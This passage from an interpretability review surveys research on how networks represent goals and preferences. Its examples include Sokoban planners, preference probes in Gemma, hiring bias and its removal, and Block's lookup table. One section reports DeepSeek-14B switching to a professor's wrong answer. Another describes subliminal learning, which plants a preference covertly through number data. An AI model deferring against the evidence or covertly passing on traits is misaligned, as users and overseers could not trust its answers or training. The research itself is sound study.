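Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Three studies have examined networks of the same design that learned the game from rewards alone. Each network has three layers of 32 channels, with each channel laid out like the board, and runs through the layers three times before every move.

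Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better when given the network's activations than when given the board. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares helped little, so the network keeps the information about each square mostly in that square's activations. Put together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

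The researchers then tested whether the network used these routes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the network's activations to make it choose the long one. This worked in 90–99% of attempts to redirect the player and 56–81% of attempts to redirect a box, depending on the layer. Random vectors worked in 4–34%. The network therefore has a plan that controls what it does. Each piece of the plan is located at one square, but the whole plan extends across the board and is present in all three layers.

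A route differs from a target, however. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) compared how well they could read various kinds of information from such a network with how often editing that information changed the network's actions as intended. The F1 score in the table penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
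|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The network's activations contain some information about which target comes next, but editing that information has little effect. This is surprising if the network plans by choosing a target, storing its choice and then looking for a route. Perhaps the network doesn't use the information, or perhaps the probe found the wrong direction in the activations. The second explanation is a serious possibility because using a probe to edit the player's direction worked at most 20.7% of the time, even when researchers counted success with any of several alternative moves. In a later study, editing the relevant channels directly worked 53.2% of the time.

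*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined all 96 of the network's channels. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from there. Another eight mostly mark the positions of the target squares. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

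The network builds its routes from both ends. Some weights start short route segments beside boxes and targets. Others extend these segments, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a segment and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

This explains how the network can prefer short routes without representing their length. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the path channels do not record length at all, though one might expect weaker activations for longer routes because each step lost the network 0.1 points in training. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. If each end grew by one square at a time, a six-square route would be complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. The researchers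 used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. In their 2024 study, they had looked for a stored value for each plan and failed to find one.

The preference for short routes is a clear case of Cummins's inexplicit information in a trained network. We know which weights produce the preference, but the same weights also build the routes, so it would be difficult to remove the preference without damaging the ability to plan, even for someone who fully understood the mechanism.

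Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They compare the activations in its path channels to scores for how good each move would be. On their account, the network represents the target squares, but it pushes boxes onto them because its weights extend routes from the targets and connect them to the boxes. This does not require a further state with the content "boxes should be on targets".

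### A language model on a grid

GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Arghal and colleagues tested, received its grids as text, with one token for each square. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to the model's success, so, unlike the mouse, it had no bias toward one corner.

To read the model's map of the grid, Arghal and colleagues gave a probe some of the model's activations and the coordinates of one square, which the probe classified as the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe classified 39.1% of squares correctly and a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% correctly. Across grid sizes, the better probe classified the goal square correctly 83–99% of the time, though it often labelled nearby squares as the goal too. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less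 than two squares off on average, even on 15 × 15 grids.

Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the two probes that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly, but the gap could also arise from a limitation of the linear probe. That probe could only add a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates, so it could not test whether the two matched. Even if two directions in the activations encoded the goal's exact row and column, the probe's score for "goal" would rise or fall steadily across the grid instead of peaking at the goal. The researchers also trained probes to estimate the number of steps to the goal, a task that does not require matching coordinates. Before the model reasoned about its move, the linear probe's average error was 3.40 steps and the other probe's was 3.16. A linear probe can therefore recover at least some information about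 the goal almost as well as the other probe.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the map that the probe recovered. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, and Arghal and colleagues attribute many of the model's errors to an inaccurate map rather than to a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the agreement is weak evidence that the model used the map. About 87% of its moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted its behaviour better than the decoded map did. Some agreement would also occur by chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid.

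As the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model has usually chosen a move by the end of its written reasoning. The target may therefore influence the action partly through that text, and a search of the activations just before the answer would miss that part.

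Patching tested this more directly. The researchers prepared pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying them at layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers together did. In a control where both grids had the same optimal move, patching left the model's move unchanged all 144 times, so the procedure was not simply disrupting the model.

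Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the choice is spread across layers. But they tested only three individual layers and all layers together, so a few layers combined might be enough. Success with all layers also shows little, because replacing every layer's activations at the tokens that describe the grid is close to giving the model a different prompt.

### The useless key

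Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Since 97.2% of its moves were optimal, these detours made up about 2% of all moves.

In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key.

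The researchers suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors worked and, even for grids with no door, stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar object and leaving out these instructions would help separate the two explanations.

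The model must register the key in some way, since the letter K in the grid affects where it goes. But its detours to the key could come from a represented subgoal, such as "get the key", or from a habit that the word "key" triggers without one. Nobody has looked inside the model to find out which. Researchers could adapt the reward devaluation experiments done with rats by telling the model in the prompt that this key opens nothing, and seeing whether the detours stop.

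### Comparing the targets

| Target | Represented? | Used? | In a small, separable part? | Whole attitude in one part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Yes | Yes | Partly: eleven channels, probably with other routes | Not found |
| Top-right corner | Unclear | Unclear | Not found | Not found |
| Sokoban target squares | Yes | Yes, to start and stop routes | Mostly in eight channels, as far as anyone has found | No: many weights contribute |
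| Goal square in GPT-OSS-20B | Yes, roughly | Probably | Not in any of the three layers tested alone | Not tested |
| Useless key | Registered, at least | Yes, in the sense that it affects moves | Not tested | Not tested |

The last column is weaker evidence against localised attitudes than it might appear, because in most of the experiments researchers looked for representations of a target's position or of a route. To test for a localised attitude in the maze network, they could search for a single edit that makes the mouse avoid cheese wherever the cheese is, without changing how well the mouse finds its way to other places. If they found one, the network would contain something like the switch that turns a light-seeking cart into a light-avoiding one.

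The third column also partly reflects how the networks were designed. In the maze and Sokoban networks, every channel is a map of the board, so a researcher can move the cheese and look for a bright spot that moves with it. This layout also makes the network more likely to keep information about a square at that square. A transformer has no built-in map, and a company or a person has no position on a board. Researchers' success in finding the cheese is therefore a poor guide to how easily they could find Northstar in a chatbot.

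## What has been found in language models that favour some things and people over others?

Researchers can look for a preference inside a language model by measuring what the model prefers, then searching its activations for something that varies with those preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*.

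### One direction for many preferences

The researchers offered each model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a short story, and recorded which one it chose. The 6,000 tasks included real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices they calculated a *utility* for each task, a score that reflects how readily the model chose it over others. The calculation allows for some randomness in the choices, so if two utilities differ by one standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, the model should choose the higher-scoring task about 84% of the time.

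The researchers then gave the model single tasks and recorded the residual stream, **x**, at the token that ends the user's turn. Using 4,000 of the tasks, they trained a linear probe to estimate utility as

**w** · **x** + b.

The probe's weights **w** form a direction in activation space, which the researchers call the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the probe's estimates correlated with the measured utilities at r = 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Because a probe could do fairly well just by recognising topics, the researchers also tested the probes on a topic left out of the training data, and r fell only to 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. Both probes also beat one trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which mainly captures what a text is about.

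To test whether the direction affects choices, they returned to prompts with two tasks, adding the vector at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. When the vector was 6% as long as a typical activation, Gemma chose the task where they added it about 99% of the time, and chose that same task about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering only one task had roughly half the effect of steering both.

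The same method hardly worked in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. In a comparable test, steering changed how often the model chose a task by 94 percentage points in Gemma and at most 6 in Qwen. That test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its components, which may make steering at a single layer less effective. Still, the causal evidence so far comes from one model, Gemma.

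Steering Gemma worked best at layer 23, but the probe read its preferences best at layer 32. This makes sense if the model evaluates each task at that task's tokens and later records its choice at the end of the prompt. Gilg and colleagues tested the later stage by presenting the same two tasks in both orders and copying the activations at the end-of-turn token from one run into the other. Copying them at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect again at layer 35. The late layers still contain the preference, but the rest of the network has already used it by then.

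The token partly carries the position of the chosen task. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, copying still reversed 31% of choices, compared with 84% when the tasks were the same. The researchers attribute the difference to a signal about the particular task. That is less certain, because a model that prefers the same task in both orders would have no reason to change its choice if it received only that same preference.

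The "preference vector" is a family of vectors, one per layer, and probes from early layers point almost at right angles to those from late ones. The steering experiment used a probe trained at layer 23, before the direction has fully settled. An auditor who found the best layer for reading a preference would therefore have to search again for the best layer for changing it.

### Does the vector represent what the model likes?

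Gilg and colleagues call a representation *evaluative* if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, "cold" describes an ice cream, while "good" evaluates it. If the vector is evaluative, its reading for a task should change when the model's preference changes but the task stays the same.

They tested this with 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic, and wrote a response fulfilling each request. When Gemma played its usual role of helpful assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 units lower on average. When it was prompted to play a cruel character called Damien Kross, they scored 1.15 units higher. With the probe trained on the text-embedding model, the harmful versions scored lower in both cases. This is good evidence that the vector does more than describe the text, but the reversal appeared only in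 Gemma when the researchers read the vector at the end of the response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

The evil character's preferences are slightly opposed to the assistant's (correlation −0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them at r = 0.24. This correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it is positive, whereas a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative one. The researchers trained a probe on each of seven personas and applied it to each of the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the other personas' choices from about 5% to 95% on average.

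But the transfer is far from perfect. Among the six personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was applied to. Probes transferred to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into a smaller Llama model. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, however, transfer between it and the assistant was essentially zero in both directions. They suggest that a smaller model may compress different personas' preferences into a shared space, much as superposition packs many features into few dimensions. An auditor couldn't assume that a direction found in a chatbot's normal persona would reveal the preferences of a persona added by further training.

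### Liking cheese without a part for liking cheese

The preference vector covers all the tasks in the pool, including stories and maths, so it can't by itself explain a liking for one particular thing. Gilg and colleagues also gave the models instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and measured how much the model's preference for each task changed. For tasks about the subject of the instruction, changes in the vector's reading correlated strongly with changes in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95).

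They then made the preferences conflict, for example by telling the model that it loves cheese but finds maths tedious and offering it a maths problem about cheese. The probe's reading still correlated with the model's choices (r = 0.88). In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the probe ranked the one matching that subject first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and in 26 of 28 in a similar test in Qwen.

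One interpretation, which goes beyond anything Gilg and colleagues claim, is a *composite account*, in which Gemma needs no component for liking cheese. On this account, Gemma has a representation of cheese, which it uses for every purpose that involves cheese, and a general evaluation, which it uses for every kind of task. The instruction links the two until the conversation ends. When a task mentions cheese, the link raises the task's evaluation, or lowers it if the instruction contains "hate". For example, if loving cheese adds 2 and finding maths tedious subtracts 1.5, a maths problem about cheese scores 0.5, and the model chooses it over anything that scores less.

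If a chatbot favoured Northstar in this way, the auditor could find its representations of the company and of the evaluation without finding the favouritism. Erasing the representation of Northstar would leave the chatbot unable to discuss the company, and erasing the evaluation would disrupt its preferences about everything. To remove only the favouritism, she would have to edit the link between them, which might be spread over many weights.

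Under this account, a model that can like or dislike any of 1,000 things needs 1,000 representations and one evaluation, with no additional component for each preference. The account also explains why a one-sentence instruction works immediately, even for subjects nobody trained the model to like.

It has two serious problems. The first is that the instruction is still in the prompt. When the model processes "you adore cheese", it may form a temporary state that links cheese to adoration, then use that state whenever cheese comes up. Such a state would be a component for liking cheese, although it would disappear when the conversation ended.

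The other problem concerns the general evaluation. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from every token, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs, even when they removed it at layer 23. So if there is a general evaluation, it can't depend on this one direction. Gemma might evaluate tasks along several directions, or the vector might steer choices only because it overlaps with the direction that determines them. A new probe trained on what remained after the removal predicted preferences almost as well on familiar topics, but did badly on unfamiliar ones. Some of Gemma's preferences may therefore have their own topic-specific representations, which the composite account denies in the case of cheese.

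Researchers could test the account more directly by copying the representation of cheese into the activations for a task about bread. If the account is right, this edit should raise the model's evaluation of the task and make the model more likely to choose it when the instruction is "you adore cheese", and do the opposite when it is "you hate cheese". If the edit made the task more attractive under both instructions, the representation of cheese would itself contain some of the attraction, and the account would be wrong. The account would also be wrong if removing a component ended the model's liking for cheese but left it able to recognise cheese and to like other things.

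### What does a model represent about its user?

A chatbot that treats people differently has to detect some difference between them, but not necessarily the one we are interested in. In 2024, researchers trained probes on a Llama model to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes were right 94–98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user.

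*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with those of a simple classifier that had no access to the model and used only short runs of words and letters from the conversation. The classifier did about as well as the probe, scoring 98% against the probe's 98% for age, for example, and 97% against 96% for education. The conversations came from role-played users, whose wording evidently revealed these attributes. The probe's accuracy therefore can't establish that the model represents its users, though it may well do so.

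Real conversations contain fewer obvious cues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that probes on two sets of real conversations mostly beat simple guessing, but only in some of the later layers. A probe that seems to detect young users may also be detecting a topic, such as homework, instead of the users' age. To avoid this, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained its probes only on introductions in which users state their group. Such a probe could still be detecting the statement itself rather than a lasting representation of the user.

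Even when a model represents the user, that representation may have no influence on how the model treats them. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), prompts to a small Llama model ended with a woman's or a man's name. Probes identified the name's gender at most 72% of the time (chance was 50%), and the names had no effect on the model's answers. Gender-associated phrasing was much easier to detect in the activations, and it did affect the answers. If a chatbot gave women different answers for this reason, its behaviour would target a way of writing, so a man who wrote the same way would get the same treatment.

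### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs and changed only the names to suggest the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender. The models showed little bias with simple prompts. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

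For four open models, the researchers averaged the activations for each group over a set of artificial decision scenarios and took the difference as a direction for race or gender. They then edited the activations as the model read the CVs. If **v** is an activation vector, **u** is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings, the edited vector is

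**v** − (**v** · **u** − b)**u**.

If the average readings along the race direction are 2 for one group and 6 for the other, b is 4, and the edit gives every candidate a reading of 4. The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1% in most cases and less than 2.5% in all cases. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

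This is some of the best evidence that a behaviour depends on a separable representation of its target. The directions came from artificial scenarios but worked on real CVs, and removing the information along them removed most of the bias while preserving most of the models' other abilities. But the edit acts on every token at every layer, so it doesn't show where in the network race starts to influence the decision. It also doesn't show where the network favours some candidates over others, because giving every candidate the same value along these directions would work just as well on a model with the opposite bias.

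Setting the readings to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, perhaps because their activations are unusually large, so Karvonen and Marks moved the readings to the midpoint instead. Large activations may also explain why, in the study of the preference vector, removing random directions from Gemma-3-27B changed 4–25% of its choices, far more than removing the preference vector did. A random direction will usually overlap slightly with any very large activation, so removing it could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to its preferences.

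On the composite account, a model might judge people by linking a representation of their group to a general judgement of competence. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such a judgement in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*. They averaged activations over expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and over beginner sentences, and took the difference between the two averages as an "expertise" direction. None of the sentences mentioned a profession. In three small models, users generally scored higher along this direction when they said they worked in the field they were asking about.

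Some scores also changed with the user's race or income when everything else stayed the same, even where the reading level of the model's answers did not change. In Gemma-2-2B, White and Black users scored higher than Hispanic and Asian users. But the pattern differed between models, and the paper's summary of the averaged results reports no significant differences by gender or race. The evidence linking group to competence is therefore weaker than the evidence for the direction itself.

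Steering along the direction changed hiring decisions. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of candidates the model would hire rose from 50% to 75% when steered one way and fell to 25% when steered the other. In Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 95% to 41%. Yet Fuentes and Mueller conclude that Llama normally relies on other attributes when it hires. If so, steering changed Llama's decisions through a direction the model doesn't ordinarily use to make them.

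A link between a group and a decision may come partly from training a model to follow instructions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Among models with this training, female candidates were 13% more likely to succeed than otherwise identical male candidates, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to succeed than White candidates, while disabled candidates were 6% less likely to succeed than others. In ten pairs of models that differed only in this training, the training increased the advantages for female and Black candidates about fivefold and made the disadvantage for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large.

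Part of this increase must be more general, because the untrained models also hardly responded to qualifications, and training more than tripled the weight on those. In Olmo-3-32B, training left the influence of all three attributes on the decision almost unchanged in the early layers. By the last layer, it had shifted the influence of race and gender in the candidate's favour and that of disability slightly against the candidate. This is consistent with the model already representing these groups and training changing how it used those representations. The change need not be in the last layers, since an early change might affect the decision only after further processing.

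### A liking for owls, learned from numbers

Training can give a model a preference that nothing in the prompt explains. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to instil such a preference using data unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same base model.

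Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the acquired preference inside the student. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's activations in a certain direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding the student's shift to the original model made that model much more likely to name the animal as its favourite. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference.

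Students acquired hardly any preference when they were trained on numbers the teacher wrote with the direction removed. The method also predicted failures. In one model, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change its stated preferences, and students didn't learn to like those animals either.

This is the closest result yet to finding a whole attitude in one separable part of a model. The standing preference is in the weights that training changed, but its main effect when the model runs is a shift along one direction. A chatbot whose liking for Northstar took this form would be fairly easy to repair.

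However, the result may depend on the training method. Blank and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them. Each addition could shift the output in at most eight directions, which could favour a solution that uses only one direction. When they trained all the weights in three models, the students did not acquire the preference. Even with the small additions, adding the direction to Qwen did not fully reproduce the liking for cats, and removing the direction did not fully remove the liking.

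*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) disputes the single-direction explanation. It compared students of two teachers that favoured cats, one because of an instruction and the other because it was steered with a "cat" vector. The student of the instructed teacher showed only a minor correlation with that vector in the layers just before the output. Blank and colleagues instead averaged over all layers and compared each student with the shift that its own teacher's instruction had caused. Both results could be right if an instruction changes activations in many ways and a single direction captures only some of them.

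The signal in the numbers is concentrated too. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens in each sequence account for about 67% of the difference that an instruction to love owls makes to token probabilities. This describes where the signal is in the training data, but a model could still store what it learns from a few tokens across many weights.

It is also unclear whether the student learns to *like* owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used only teachers that favoured their animal, so a student might have acquired the concept without the preference. A model in which the concept of owls was always active would probably name an owl when asked for its favourite animal. Blank and colleagues found the student's shift even on prompts about numbers, where no animal was under discussion, which fits this possibility.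 But they also mention that a student that likes cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, which a constantly active concept of cats wouldn't explain. A better test would be to train students on numbers from a teacher that hates owls. If those students also started to name owls as their favourite, they would have learned the concept and not the attitude.

### Deferring to a professor

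Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for a mechanism of deference and didn't find one. They gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a note saying that a Stanford professor believed a wrong answer. In 48 cases, the model answered correctly without the note and switched to the professor's answer with it.

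The researchers copied activations from the run without the note into the run with it. They measured R, the proportion of the model's original preference for the right answer over the professor's that this restored. If a component carried the professor's influence, R should be higher when the model had switched than in control cases where it had not. They ran seven tests.

| Test | What it examined | Higher R where the model switched? |
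|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Cases compared with controls on similar questions | No |
| Answer position | Whether the effect came only from the position of the suggested answer | No |
| After reasoning | The same comparison once the model had finished reasoning | No |
| Cross-fit layers | Candidate layers chosen on other cases | No |
| Scan | Six layers and the last 24 token positions, searched one site at a time | Yes |
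| Selected sites | The best sites from the scan, patched together | No |
| Held-out test | Sites chosen on some cases and tested on others | No |

A scan of 144 combinations of layer and position will often find one that looks promising by chance, and this scan's result did not hold up in the two follow-up tests.

Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Susceptibility to authority may be distributed and depend on context, so no single direction or site accounts for it, or the methods may have been too limited to find the mechanism.

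The way they measured R gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Suppose the model prefers the right answer by 3 points without the note and the wrong one by 1 point with it. A patch that brings the preference back to 1 point in favour of the right answer has restored 2 of the 4 points lost, so R is 0.5. In a control case, the note might reduce the preference only from 3 points to 2.8. A patch that restores those 0.2 points gets an R of 1, although it moved the preference only a tenth as far. The researchers acknowledge that these differences in scale limit what a negative result can show about the strength of the mechanism.

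The scan also left out the most obvious place to look, the note about the professor, which comes before the question. It covered only the last 24 tokens before the answer, and by then the professor's influence might already be in the model's written reasoning. A representation of the professor as someone to believe could sit in a few activations at the start of the prompt, where the scan would have missed it.

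## What can behaviour alone establish about internal structure?

DeepSeek-14B's answers showed that it deferred to the professor, although searches of its activations did not reveal how. Suppose an auditor can ask a system anything, as often as she likes, but can't look inside it. How much could she learn about whether and where the system represents its target?

### A machine that looks everything up

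In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that line and prints the line that follows. After the person replies, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. Block held that the machine has no intelligence of its own, so whether a system is intelligent must depend partly on how it produces its behaviour.

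A lookup table could replace the network that steers a mouse to cheese. It would list the network's move for every possible picture of a maze. The mouse would reach the cheese as often as before, but no entry in the table would represent cheese.

Nobody could build such a table for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepted that his machine was impossible in practice, but this didn't affect his argument, which was about what intelligence is. Size does matter to an auditor, because a model with a trillion stored numbers must reuse the same machinery for many prompts. That makes an internal state for a common target more likely, though not certain. Size rules out very little for a narrow behaviour, since a chatbot could easily store a separate score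 for every product in a catalogue.

### The same function from different insides

Even two systems that use the same information in the same calculation can arrange that information differently. Suppose a chatbot gives each product the score 2c − p, where c is 1 if Northstar makes the product and p is 1 if the product is expensive (otherwise each is 0). Here are two versions of the chatbot, each with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂.

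| | Separate version | Mixed version |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | c | 0.6c + 0.8p |
| h₂ | p | 0.8c − 0.6p |
| Score | 2h₁ − h₂ = 2c − p | 0.4h₁ + 2.2h₂ = 2c − p |
| Score without h₁ | −p | 1.76c − 1.32p |
| Score without h₂ | 2c | 0.24c + 0.32p |

The two versions behave identically on every product. In the separate version, deleting h₁ removes the favouritism and leaves the penalty for expensive products unchanged. In the mixed version, deleting either unit leaves some favouritism and changes the treatment of expensive products, because the favouritism lies along a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), that spans both units.

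Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed all the ways a two-layer linear network can solve a task. In such a network, the matrix W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations, and W₂ turns those into the output, W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations change, but the output stays the same because Q⁻¹Q cancels out.

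The hidden layer can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel it. This makes the hidden activations almost arbitrary. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged a network's representations of different items in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits so that its activations on 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while its answers stayed the same on the whole training set.

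Training would be unlikely to produce contrived internal representations. Braun and colleagues show that, in linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, while accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. For example, a network could multiply its input by 4 using the weights 2 and 2, or 0.1 and 40. If noise adds 0.1 to the first weight, the network multiplies by 2.1 × 2 = 4.2 in the first case and 0.2 × 40 = 8 in the second. Pressure to avoid such errors might explain why brains and trained networks often arrive at similar, orderly representations. But a particular system could give the same answers with or without orderly representations, so an auditor who assumes they are orderly is relying on how such systems usually develop.

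Networks that nobody rearranged by hand can differ just as much internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by picking the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the first one's output.

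In the bred network, the skull's symmetry appears in early layers, different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth, and changing a single weight can open the mouth. The copy is a patchwork with no symmetry until the last layer, and changing any one of its weights distorts the picture. The researchers also examined the copy along other axes, in case it was just as orderly there, as the mixed version of the chatbot is, but it still looked disordered. A search for the part that controls the mouth would therefore succeed in the bred network and apparently fail in the copy.

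It is safer to infer an internal difference from different behaviour than to infer internal similarity from similar behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that if two models behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But models that perform a task similarly can still differ in the information they discard as irrelevant to it, according to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026). More demanding tasks leave less room for such differences, and a model that has to reconstruct its entire input can't discard anything.

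### What a capable agent must have learned

Achieving a demanding enough set of goals can require an agent to have particular information about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for any agent that meets certain conditions, regardless of how it works or how it was trained. Their result partly answers Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model of the world.

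The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions to choose from.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- Someone gives the agent its goals. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
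- The agent is competent but need not be perfect, and it doesn't choose at random.

An observer who can see what the agent does when given various goals can then estimate the probability of any transition, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the observer's estimate of it. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error in P̂ is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

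The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door half the time, and a robot has to pull it 25 times. The robot can succeed in either of two ways:

- step left first, and then have the door open at most k times
- step right first, and then have the door open more than k times.

If k is 5, the door will almost certainly open more often than that, so a competent robot steps right. If k is 20, it steps left. The observer raises k from 0 until the robot switches from right to left. There is a 65.5% chance that the door opens more than 11 times, and the same chance that it opens at most 13 times, so a perfect robot switches at k = 12 or k = 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, much closer than the theorem guarantees. (Each pull involves two subgoals, pulling the lever and getting the required result. With the first step, that makes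 a depth of 51.)

Behaviour reveals less about a less competent agent. With δ = 0.75, the maximum error in the example doubles to 0.2. The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover. If the door opens only 1% of the time, the error bound is about 0.02 even for a perfect agent, which is twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while having little information about rare events.

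Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. But these agents planned with explicit models of the environment, so the experiment tests how well the method recovers an existing model. Only the proof covers agents built without an explicit one.

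A second theorem shows that if an agent seeks only immediate outcomes, we can't infer any limits on the transition probabilities from its behaviour, even if it always makes the best choice. Suppose two levers are equally likely to open the door. The agent does equally well with either lever whether that likelihood is 10% or 90%, so we can't infer the likelihood from its choice. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

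### Agents that can't see where they are

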